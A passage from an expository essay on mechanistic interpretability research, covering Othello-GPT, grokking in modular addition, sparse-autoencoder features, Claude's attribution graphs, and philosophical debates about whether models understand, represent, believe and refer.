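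They also cite a rule that earlier researchers found in layer 1. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron shifts the network's encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is a good guess, but the rules of Othello don't guarantee it. The disc on A4 may have trapped a diagonal line instead and left B4 as it was. Other parts of the network then have to correct the error.

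To test whether the rules described what the neurons did, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern. They compared positions where that pattern made a square legal with positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. For the 48 squares outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. So the neurons partly do what their rules describe, but in most cases something else kept the probability up, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 did not fit a short rule, perhaps because they follow longer rules or work only in groups.

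Present evidence suggests that Othello-GPT tracks the board largely by combining many local rules, some of them fallible. This isn't necessarily a poor substitute for knowing the rules of the game. A network that has to check every square at once, in a few layers, can hardly avoid making many small checks in parallel, and a program written by hand under the same constraints might do the same.

How well a network tracks the board also depends on its training data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested whether Othello models predict the same next moves after two different openings that lead to the same board. The model trained on random games did well, but the one trained on real games failed for most pairs of openings. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, add that the model trained on real games produced mostly invalid games when researchers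 replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. They conclude that a model can score almost perfectly on legal-move tests and board probes while probably relying on memorised statistics about sequences.

Cao and colleagues also measured the total probability that the model trained on random games gave to illegal moves. It rose during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. Li and colleagues had reported a much lower figure, 0.01%, because they counted only the model's top choice. Cao and colleagues then trained linear probes that could accurately distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, but they have not yet tested whether the model uses this information.

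### Addition on a circle

Researchers have come closer to a complete explanation of a network with a simpler task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, as hours do after 12, so 50 + 80 gives 17 rather than 130. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers.

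It turned out that the network treats numbers as angles. It adds two numbers by adding their angles, and then finds the number whose angle matches the result. A number n becomes the angle

n × k × 360° / 113

where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For k = 14, each step from one number to the next is about 44.6°. If we leave out full turns, 50 becomes 70.1° and 80 becomes 328.1°.

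The network does not encode these angles directly, but as cosines and sines:

cos 70.1° ≈ 0.341 and sin 70.1° ≈ 0.940

cos 328.1° ≈ 0.849 and sin 328.1° ≈ −0.528

The attention step and the MLP then combine them in the way that two identities from school trigonometry prescribe. If a and b are the two angles,

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b ≈ 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) ≈ 0.786

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b ≈ 0.940 × 0.849 + 0.341 × (−0.528) ≈ 0.618

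The angle with this cosine and sine is 38.2°, which is also the angle for 17.

To find the answer, the last part of the network scores every number from 0 to 112 by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the angle for the sum. The number 17 scores 1, the highest possible, but 25 scores 0.998 because eight steps of 44.6° make almost a full turn. The network therefore needs several frequencies. When k = 35, the angles for 17 and 25 point in nearly opposite directions, and 25 scores −0.990. If we add the scores for all five frequencies with equal weight, 17 gets 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

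Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network works like this. A formula that adds up such cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network's predictions much worse. Keeping only those five reduced its loss, a measure of prediction error, by 70%.

They also explained a puzzling feature of the network's training. The network soon got all its training sums right but kept failing on new ones. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*, after a science-fiction word for deep understanding.

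The change inside the network was more gradual. Nanda and colleagues checked how much the network relied on the circle method by removing the five frequencies at different points in training and testing it on sums it had already seen. At first this made little difference, because the network had memorised the answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the frequencies harmed performance more and more, so the network was already coming to rely on the circle method, though it still did badly on new sums. Over the next 4,600 passes, it lost most of what it had memorised, and its accuracy on new sums rose sharply.

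The main cause was weight decay, a part of the training procedure that constantly pushes the parameters towards zero. The circle method can do every sum with smaller parameters than the network needs to memorise thousands of separate answers, so weight decay favoured the method once it worked. The jump did not occur without weight decay or something similar. It also did not occur when the network had enough training data, because accuracy on old and new sums then improved together.

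Later work shows that this result extends beyond one network, but that it is not a general account of how networks add. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the late jump and the trigonometric method in a model that produces images. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings can lead to different circuits for the same sums. Nanda and colleagues also note that their analysis took a great deal of manual work, and that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks.

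### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In a large model, individual neurons are hard to interpret because the model represents more features than it has neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried to separate the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of directions from a long list:

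activations ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, and each f is a number giving that direction's strength. Training penalises the autoencoder for inaccurate copies and for using many directions at once, so most of the f's are zero for any given token. The longest list had about 34 million directions, of which, on average, fewer than 300 were active per token.

One of these directions became known as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The name is justified only if the feature responds to the bridge however it is presented (*sensitivity*) and to little else (*specificity*). Beckmann and Queloz report that it responded to indirect descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". Anthropic found that it also responded to Japanese, Chinese and Greek text about the bridge. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the autoencoder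 only on text.

To test how specific the Golden Gate Bridge feature is, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 examples on which it was active. Where the feature was strongly active, the text was nearly always about the bridge. Where it was weakly active, the text might be about a similar bridge or another tourist attraction. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming a feature after its strongest examples, because the bridge is irrelevant most of the time this feature is active. Both observations can be correct, because strong activity is much rarer than weak activity. The name describes what the feature responds to most strongly, but we don't know what its weak activity does.

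Templeton and colleagues also held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Claude normally answered that it had no physical form when asked, but with the feature amplified it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and suspension cables. It also brought other conversations back to the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version. The experiment shows that the feature can affect what Claude writes, but it is weaker evidence about the feature's ordinary role, because the feature never reaches that strength in normal use.

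The method leaves a lot out. Templeton and colleagues analysed only one layer, halfway through the model. Their autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in its activations, so up to 35% may have been missing. About 65% of the directions on the longest list were "dead", meaning that none was active on any of 10 million tokens. Nobody can check how many features the autoencoder missed, because there is no list of Claude's true features to compare against.

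Othello-GPT allows a check of this kind, because we know what is on the board. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which Robert Huben and others used sparse autoencoders and found only 9 of 180 features of the board. Results also vary with the autoencoder's design. Of the eight designs Cao and colleagues used to look for signs of illegal moves, several but not all worked better than the raw activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders valuable and presents a new variety.

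### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not explain. They built a *replacement model*, which imitates the original but has 30 million features in place of the MLP neurons. For each prompt, they used it to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features raised or lowered the activity of which others. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

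Claude completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. According to the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour the output "Austin". There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two steps.

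When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Claude, the Texas features became weaker, while the features that favour naming a capital hardly changed. They then gave Claude the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. When they replaced the Texas features with these California features in the Dallas prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that, at least for this prompt, Claude's answer depended on an intermediate step that represents the state.

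The rhyme that ended in "rabbit" also comes from their study. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both and added a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed how the next line was likely to end, but only when they did it at the line break. They found features for a word chosen in advance in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Claude may not have chosen a word ahead of time, or the replacement model may have lacked the feature for it.

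Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, write the 5 and carry the 1. Its training text contains many explanations of that method, so Claude could have learned to give the explanation separately from learning to add.

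We should be careful about generalising from these cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say that even in these, their findings capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also had to choose which features to group together and what to call them.

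Some of the limits come from the replacement model. It doesn't reproduce Claude's activations exactly, so the researchers add correction terms, which nobody can interpret. It also copies Claude's attention patterns and treats them as fixed, so the graph can show that information about Dallas contributed to the answer, but not why attention carried that information to the end of the sentence. Two models can also produce the same output through different mechanisms, so a path in the graph may not exist in Claude. Lindsey and colleagues therefore relied most on experiments that changed what Claude wrote.

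### What a model can report

The sum shows that a model's report of its method can differ from the method it used. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper about which internal states a model can report. According to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the paper's main claim is that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and use in reasoning, and that much more of its processing is automatic. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human mind in which a small amount of information becomes available to many mental processes at once.

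In one experiment, the researchers trained a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to state in extra turns added after a conversation the principles it should follow. They didn't train it to behave differently in the conversation itself, but its rate of dishonesty on a test for made-up information fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the directions that this training had added to the workspace, the rate rose back to 0.22, so most of the improvement seems to have depended on those directions. Other researchers have reproduced the paper's core claims in Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different company.

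The method can only identify a representation that corresponds to a single token, so it may miss ideas that take a phrase to express. The researchers also accept that well-practised behaviour may bypass the workspace, in which case the method would not detect it. Simple addition could be an example, with the two paths running automatically while the model's explanation comes from something else. But the work on addition used an older model and a different method, so for now this is only a guess.

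## Do findings about a model's internals show that it understands?

Othello-GPT, the small network that learned Othello from lists of moves, encodes the discs on the board and uses this information to predict legal moves. That is a result about activations and moves. To conclude that Othello-GPT understands the position, we have to add a bridge principle. Written out in full, the inference might be:

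1. Othello-GPT's activations encode whether each square is empty, holds a disc of the player about to move, or holds an opponent's disc. When researchers edit this encoding, the predicted moves change to suit the edited board.
2. An encoding that works like this is an up-to-date internal model of the position, and the network relies on it.
3. Any system that relies on an up-to-date internal model of a situation understands that situation.
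4. So Othello-GPT understands the position on the board.

The experiments support step 1 well, and step 2 is mostly description. Step 3 is the bridge principle, which no experiment on Othello-GPT could establish. We can only test it on cases where we already have an opinion. It correctly implies that a woman who plays blindfold and keeps track of the discs in her head understands the position. More awkwardly, it also implies that an ordinary Othello program understands the position, because the program stores the 64 squares in memory, updates them after each move and checks them to find the legal moves. Anyone who finds this hard to accept has to tighten the principle, perhaps by requiring that the system worked out for itself how to model the board, and then explain why that matters.

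The same experiments may not support the conclusion under a stricter principle. Millière and Buckner note that cognitive scientists often expect a "world model" to let a system try out possible futures before it acts. There is no evidence that Othello-GPT tries out sequences of moves before it plays. Even under the generous principle, the conclusion applies only to the board position, not to the game as a whole, because training on random moves could not teach the network any strategy.

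Beckmann and Queloz retell a story that makes the generous principle attractive. It comes from Li, one of the researchers who built Othello-GPT. You and a friend play Othello by an open window and call out your moves. After many games, a crow outside starts calling out moves, nearly all legal. On its perch you find two sorts of seeds arranged in a grid that matches your board. You rearrange some of them, and the crow's next call is legal only in the new arrangement. It would be hard to deny that the crow is following the game. But the story is convincing partly because most of us already think that crows notice things. If we had found the seeds inside a machine on the windowsill, we would agree that the machine kept track of the discs but might still wonder whether it understood anything.

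### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose three bridge principles, each of which connects a kind of understanding with a kind of mechanism.

*Conceptual understanding* requires features that bring together different appearances of one thing. The main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Another feature in the same model responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, which have little in common except that they transport people. In 2025 Tarng and colleagues found a feature for eyes that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages and also to the colon in the typed face ":)".

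*State-of-the-world understanding* requires connections between features that match the facts. Suppose, to simplify, that one neuron in an MLP layer stands for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for being in San Francisco. A large weight between them stores the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco, because activity in one produces activity in the other. In a real model each feature involves many neurons, but the principle is the same. Facts of this kind stay fixed after training, but Othello-GPT also revises its record of the board while it runs.

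*Principled understanding* requires a circuit that replaces many separate facts with one procedure. The clearest case is the network that adds modulo 113 by adding angles. Many models also contain an *induction head*, a circuit that continues repeated patterns. When "Michael Jordan" occurs in a text, one attention head marks "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". If "Michael" occurs again, a later head finds the mark and copies "Jordan". This procedure is general and works equally well on random strings, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding because it doesn't connect any facts.

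Even the best case of principled understanding is narrow. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish "crystallized" understanding, which a model acquires in training, from the "fluid" kind, which would let it discover a new principle while it runs. The network for addition modulo 113 has only the crystallized kind. A child who understands why 9 + 5 makes 2 on a clock can soon add the same way with the seven days of the week, but the network can't switch to another modulus without retraining.

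A single model can have mechanisms at all three tiers and many that involve no understanding. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix". When Claude 3.5 continues "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway starts from "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general, including football. Another starts from the name and favours basketball, and the combined effect of the two produces the answer.

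In 2025, Merullo and colleagues found broader evidence of the mix by separating the parts of a model that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. When they removed the specialised parts, the model became worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given. It therefore makes sense to ask which mechanisms produced a particular answer, but not which tier a model has reached.

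### Does "seeing connections" beg the question?

Because many epistemologists accept that understanding consists in seeing connections, Beckmann and Queloz start from this idea and do not argue for it at length. A critic may suspect that this starting point already contains their conclusion.

A critic who thinks that models only count which words occur together can accept the definition without conceding that models understand. That critic can still predict that nobody will find one feature that responds to the bridge in both Greek text and photographs, a prediction that turned out to be wrong. Philosophers developed the definition to describe people, so it wasn't designed to suit machines.

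The difficulty is with the word "seeing". A smoke alarm responds to burning toast and to burning curtains, but it doesn't see what they have in common. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to a much wider range of inputs, which may be a difference of kind or only of scale. If seeing a connection requires that it be apparent to someone, a feature that registers the connection isn't enough. A critic who thinks this will say that Beckmann and Queloz assumed what they needed to prove. But the two often write more cautiously of a "functional analogue" of understanding, which the same critic could accept.

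Beckmann and Queloz's best answer is that people show they have grasped a connection by handling new cases and saying what would have happened if things had been different. The modular addition network passes part of this test, because it correctly computes sums it never saw in training. But this answer also brings Beckmann and Queloz closer to an ability-based account. The circuit now matters because it explains an ability, and a well-organised circuit that gave the network no such ability would not count as understanding.

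### When does an internal state represent something?

All three tiers assume that features represent things. Engineers often call any activation pattern a representation if it correlates with something in the input, but that standard is too weak. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, yet a classifier trained to detect them could find them in the values the model computes. Few people would say that the climate model understands jet streams, and a sceptic can likewise deny that a network understands a board just because a probe can read the board's state from its activations.

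Millière and Buckner describe a stricter standard on which philosophers have largely converged. An internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. The possibility of error is the hardest to explain. Suppose a nerve cell in a frog fires when a fly passes and sometimes when a bee does. If the cell represents whatever makes it fire, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. To say that it is wrong about the bee, we need to know what the cell is for. Evolution may determine this for a frog, and training may for a model, but then the answer depends on the system's history and not on its present wiring.

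In 2023 Harding proposed ways of testing for representation in language models. Millière and Buckner illustrate them with subject-verb agreement. For example, a model should continue "The key to the cabinets" with "is".

- *Information.* A probe has to be able to read from the activations whether the subject of a new sentence is singular or plural.
- *Use.* Erasing this information has to impair the model's verb agreement, as it did in the experiment that Millière and Buckner cite.
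- *Error.* Researchers look for sentences that the model gets wrong, for instance by continuing "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the probe reads "plural", they push the activations towards "singular". If the model then writes "is", the mistake probably arose because the model had misrepresented the subject.

The test for error is useful because its result could have been different. If the probe had read "singular" when the model wrote "are", the fault would lie later in the process. Even a good result does not show that the state is *supposed* to track number, because that also requires a theory of what the state is for.

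Beckmann and Queloz answer the objection about jet streams with three facts about Othello-GPT. First, probes can read the board using simple weighted sums, which suggests that the network encodes it in a tidy format. Second, the directions for neighbouring squares lie near one another, forming a rough picture of the grid. Third, editing the encoding changes the network's moves. The third fact gives their answer most of its support. The picture of the grid is weaker evidence than it looks, because Li and colleagues found a fainter version of it with probes they trained on random transformations of the moves, and nobody has shown that the network uses the layout.

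Something can represent without understanding. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature, the heating depends on the bend, and a candle underneath will make the strip misrepresent the room's temperature. The strip meets all three requirements for representation, and we know what it is for, but the thermostat doesn't understand heating. On a model-based account, representation may be necessary for understanding, but a bridge principle must require more.

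### Can a probe find a belief?

A model that understood a lease would presumably take some things to be true, for example that an axolotl is an amphibian. This is more than having features for axolotls and amphibians. Both features could be active in a model that accepted the statement, rejected it or was merely translating it. According to Millière and Buckner, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 that an internal state has to meet four conditions before we count it as something like a belief:

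- *Accuracy.* The state should generally go with the truth. People have false beliefs too, but a state with no connection to the truth would be a poor candidate.
- *Coherence.* If it marks "Axolotls are amphibians" as true, it should mark "Axolotls are not amphibians" as false.
- *Uniformity.* The method that reads it for statements about animals should also work for statements about cities or sums.
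- *Use.* The model should rely on it in producing its answers.

In another study from 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular methods of training probes to tell when a model takes a statement to be true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they were trained on. This could happen if a probe responded to familiar pairings such as "Paris" with "capital of France" but ignored the word "not". It would then wrongly classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as true and "Paris is not the capital of Spain" as false. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that the probes had picked up something like whether a simple positive sentence occurs on Wikipedia.

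The result counts against the probes. It doesn't show that models have no beliefs, because a better method might find a state that meets all four conditions.

Keeling and Street argued in 2025 that it is even harder to measure how confident a model is. If we ask the model how confident it is, the number it gives depends partly on chance. If we ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears, the result depends on user-controlled settings, such as the amount of randomness. Token probabilities are no better, because they measure how likely a word is to come next, not how confident the model is in a claim. A model could give "Canberra" a low probability as the next token only because it is about to start its answer with "The", as in "The capital is Canberra".

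Grzankowski and colleagues call the question of how strict the conditions for belief should be the specificity problem. If the conditions include the discomfort people usually feel when they meet evidence against what they believe, models may well have no beliefs, but if acting on information is enough, even a chess program has them. The problem affects every comparison between people and models.

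David Chalmers proposed a way around it in 2025 with his programme of *propositional interpretability*, which aims to find "generalized" attitudes to whole propositions. These play some of the roles of belief and desire but needn't share every feature of the human versions. This seems sensible, since researchers can look for a state that guides a model's answers without first settling whether it believes things exactly as we do. But even if they found such an attitude, we would again need a bridge principle to tell whether having it is enough for understanding.

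### Why not just talk to it?

Cappelen and Dever think that this whole approach starts in the wrong place. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask some Mandarin speakers to talk to her. Nobody begins with a theory of what a language is and then checks whether Nora fits it. Biologists could likewise find frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. Cappelen and Dever's own argument begins with what anyone can observe:

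1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them.
2. Whatever understands questions knows what the words mean. Whatever reliably gives correct answers on a subject knows things about it, and so has beliefs. Whatever answers a question acts, and so has intentions and goals.
3. So ChatGPT knows what words mean and has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

They offer this as an argument from evidence, not as a definition. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. They think that we likewise have little reason to doubt what we observe about ChatGPT just because we can imagine machines that talk without understanding.

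To further support the observation, Cappelen and Dever add that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without. They say we hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for an automaton, and they would put our success rate well over 99%. They accept that ELIZA, the therapist program from the 1960s, fooled some people, but say the illusion rarely survived a longer conversation.

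They also argue that interpretability can't settle the matter in either direction. Suppose a speaker's brain contains the rules of English grammar but normally produces sentences by quick shortcuts, which the rules corrected while she was learning. A scan of her brain as she talks would find only the shortcuts, but she is following the rules. She would still be following them if the corrections had come from other people. So a failure to find rules or logical steps inside a model doesn't show that it isn't reasoning. Finding something inside it doesn't show that it is reasoning, either. Researchers may generate the image that most strongly activates part of a network and see a dog's snout in it, but the image is only an arrangement of pixels that the researchers call a snout. Similarly, if a group of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, their shape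 wouldn't make your thoughts about Argentina.

The best reply is that our success rate in attributing understanding may not carry over to language models. We achieved it in a world where almost everything that could hold a conversation was human. Cappelen and Dever mention this worry in a footnote and answer that we also attribute minds to fictional creatures that look nothing like us. But those creatures don't test our accuracy, because writers create them to have minds. Language models are a new kind of case because their training rewards them for producing the words from which we infer understanding in people. Those words are therefore much weaker evidence of understanding when a model produces them.

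Cappelen and Dever also accept that other evidence can defeat an observation, and they give memorised answers as an example of answering without reasoning. Interpretability can help to establish whether an answer was memorised. Their argument justifies starting from what models do, but it doesn't make the internals irrelevant. The snout example counts against labels that rest only on how a feature looks. It counts less against a label when researchers have changed the feature and seen the answer change as the label predicts.

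### Have researchers mistaken statistics for things?

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), in *Reify This*, criticise the labels more harshly, as *reification*, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. Their central example is the IQ test. Early psychologists such as Charles Spearman found that people's scores on different tests were correlated. They used *factor analysis*, which condenses many correlations into a few underlying factors, and concluded that the main factor was a real thing, intelligence. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that factor analysis can produce a main factor from any set of figures. Measurements of oak trees, boat speeds, cats' whiskers and film reviews would also yield one, and nobody would think that it stood for anything.

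Weatherby and colleagues regard the sparse autoencoder, the tool that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, as a modern form of factor analysis. It always produces a list of directions, and someone then has to say what they mean. Researchers often leave this to another language model, which can produce odd labels. In one case the text was "Homer takes us on an epic journey" and the label was "numeric values and related words". Such examples show that labels can be wrong when nobody checks them. But Weatherby and colleagues took them from later experiments by other researchers, so the examples don't show that the label of the bridge feature is wrong.

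*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) provides better evidence for the criticism. It compares trained networks with networks whose parameters are random. An automatic scoring method rated the features of both as about equally easy to interpret, across several model sizes. A random network has learned nothing, but it turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can presumably find a direction that responds to that word, and the direction will get a sensible label. That label describes the input text rather than anything the network has learned.

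The reply is that interpretability researchers can change what they have labelled and see what happens, whereas Spearman had no way of turning up a person's general intelligence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are causal and falsifiable, and by that standard a label that merely fits some examples isn't yet an explanation. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the features they had labelled "Texas" with those they had labelled "California", Claude named Sacramento instead of Austin as the capital. Arbitrary labels would have given no reason to expect that answer. In the Othello-GPT work, the researchers took their labels from the rules of the game, not from an autoencoder.

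The reply applies only to the features that someone has tested in this way, which are a tiny fraction of the millions on the lists. Weatherby and colleagues are therefore right to distrust the lists as a dictionary of a model's concepts. They also accuse the field of "mistaking a probability distribution for a reasoning soul", but poor labels don't support that accusation. A researcher can claim that Claude uses an intermediate step about Texas without believing that the model has a soul.

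### Wittgenstein and the formula in the head

Followers of Wittgenstein could accept every label given to a model's internals and still deny that the internals show whether it understands. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, he describes a man who watches someone write down a series of numbers and suddenly says "Now I can go on!" A formula may have occurred to him, but Wittgenstein points out that this could have happened without his understanding the series. We are right to say that he understood if he goes on correctly and his past experience with such formulas makes it reasonable to expect that he will. A formula in a network's activations seems no more sufficient for understanding than a formula in the man's head. Cappelen and Dever come close to this view when they say that other people's corrections can be part of what makes someone a follower of a rule.

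One can reply that we only ever see a model apply a rule correctly in a sample of cases, and that we can use a circuit to predict what it will do in the rest. Both Ryle and a follower of Wittgenstein could accept this reply, because it treats the circuit as evidence of an ability and not as the understanding itself.

Disagreement remains about cases where the sample includes every possible question. There are only 12,769 sums modulo 113, so a network that has memorised every answer and a network that adds angles can give exactly the same answers. On a model-based account, only the network that adds angles has any understanding of modular addition. If going on correctly is all that counts, the two are equal. Many people will feel that the memorising network lacks something, which favours the model-based account. A follower of Wittgenstein can say that we feel this because we picture a pupil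 who has learned a table by heart and couldn't explain an answer or use a different modulus. But neither network can do those things, so perhaps neither understands.

### What do failures show?

A model that contains good and bad mechanisms side by side will sometimes fail at tasks that it seems able to do. Grzankowski and colleagues set out the argument that sceptics build on such failures:

1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed at every type of task for which that ability is enough.
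2. The model fails at a task of that type.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes.

This is often good reasoning. If a student does well in her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance in other teachers' tests, the tutor should suspect that she has memorised the answers. But linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished *competence*, what someone knows or is able to do, from *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired speaker makes grammatical mistakes without having forgotten her language. Similarly, earlier language models were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", but they may have received the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to its letters. In that case, the error came from the form of the input more than from an inability to count.

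Other failures look worse, such as models' answers to altered versions of an old riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models kept giving this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died or stressed that the surgeon was a man. People make a seemingly similar mistake, so this error alone may not show that models only repeat what they have read. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, the question is familiar enough that many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. But people usually see their mistake as soon as someone repeats the name "Moses" with emphasis. We should check whether a model does the same before we treat the two mistakes as alike.

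It is also unclear how new a test has to be. If we change only the names in a riddle, the model may have seen practically the same riddle in training. If we change a lot more, we may be testing a different ability.

Interpretability can help most here, because researchers can sometimes use it to distinguish missing competence from poor performance. Both people and models are more likely to accept a valid argument when its statements are believable than when they are absurd. In 2025 Kim and colleagues found a circuit that processes the form of such arguments regardless of their content, but other mechanisms that respond to the content can override it. From the models' answers alone, we might have suspected that they don't follow logical form at all. On a model-based account, such a language model has some understanding of logic that it doesn't always use. Someone who thinks understanding is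 an ability may credit it with less, since its ability to follow logical form is weak if it fails whenever the subject matter is odd.

Beckmann and Queloz see an important difference between models and people. Both rely on shortcuts, but people can notice that a shortcut has misled them and can try to explain many things by a few principles. Models seem to have little central control over their mechanisms, so we can't tell from a long run of good answers whether a sound method or many shortcuts produced them. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we can't trust models as we trust someone with a more unified understanding. This conclusion concerns reliability and is compatible with their claim that models understand some things.

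We can't always find out which method a model used by asking it. When Claude added 36 and 59, it estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another, but it said that it had carried the 1. This doesn't show that it can't add. A native speaker of English says "an hour" and "a university" without hesitation, but if asked for the rule, she may say that "an" goes before words that begin with a vowel. If she means vowel letters, her rule gets both examples wrong. We would still believe that she knows how to use "an", but we would stop relying on her account of how she does it. The mismatch does count against Claude in one respect. If understanding is seeing connections, Claude had not connected what it could say about addition with what it did when it added.

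The text that "reasoning" models write before they answer has a similar weakness. Millière and Buckner cite studies from 2025 in which the logical quality of this text had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right. Some models even did better after training on nonsensical steps. A written argument can still be good evidence if we judge it on its merits, as we do with a proof, rather than as a record of what happened inside the model.

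By late 2026, models had proved theorems that had been open for decades. They can't have copied the proofs, because none existed, so it is very hard to maintain that models only repeat what they have read. The proofs also weaken any argument from a failed riddle to a general inability to reason, since a system can evidently do original mathematics and still fail at something easy. Step 1 of the sceptic's argument therefore now looks too strong. The proofs also look more like fluid than crystallized understanding, because the models had to find arguments that their training text did not contain.

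How much a model's proof shows about its understanding depends partly on how the model found the proof. If the model produced thousands of attempts and a proof checker rejected all but one, the proof is just as valid, but it is weaker evidence that the model grasped why the theorem is true. A mathematician could find out more by asking the model which assumptions the theorem needs, or by changing a definition and asking it to repair the argument. The circuits that researchers have traced so far mostly explain single words or short answers, so these questions are currently a better test of whether a model understands a research proof than examining its internals.

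## Does what a model means depend on facts outside it?

A mathematician who questions a model about its proof assumes that its words are about something, and that "prime" means the same in its answers as in her questions. Researchers who look for the circuit behind an answer usually assume this too. But many philosophers of language hold that what a word refers to depends partly on history, surroundings or community. If this view, *externalism about content*, is right, the same word could mean different things in two systems that are exactly alike inside.

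### Twin Earth and the ant

Putnam argued for externalism in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) with a story about a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows this. An Englishman and his double on Twin Earth both call their liquid "water" and believe the same things about it, but the Englishman's word refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that when chemists later analysed the liquid, they discovered what water was and didn't change the meaning of "water". This is their reply to the objection that the word got its precise meaning only through that analysis.

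The two men can't be exactly alike, because human bodies are mostly water. Language models make a cleaner example. Suppose that people on both planets had written exactly the same texts by 1750, and that someone on each planet trains a network on them, using the same starting parameters and procedure. The two networks will have identical parameters and identical activations for every prompt. If their words refer to anything, "water" refers to H₂O in one network's output and to XYZ in the other's. No probe or intervention on the networks could reveal this difference, because they are internally identical.

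So examining a model's internals alone can't settle what its words refer to. Interpretability researchers also rely on outside facts. Anthropic's researchers could name the Golden Gate Bridge feature only because they already knew which texts and pictures were about the bridge. The Twin Earth argument works well for names and for words for substances and species, but it is hard to think of a similar story about the word "and".

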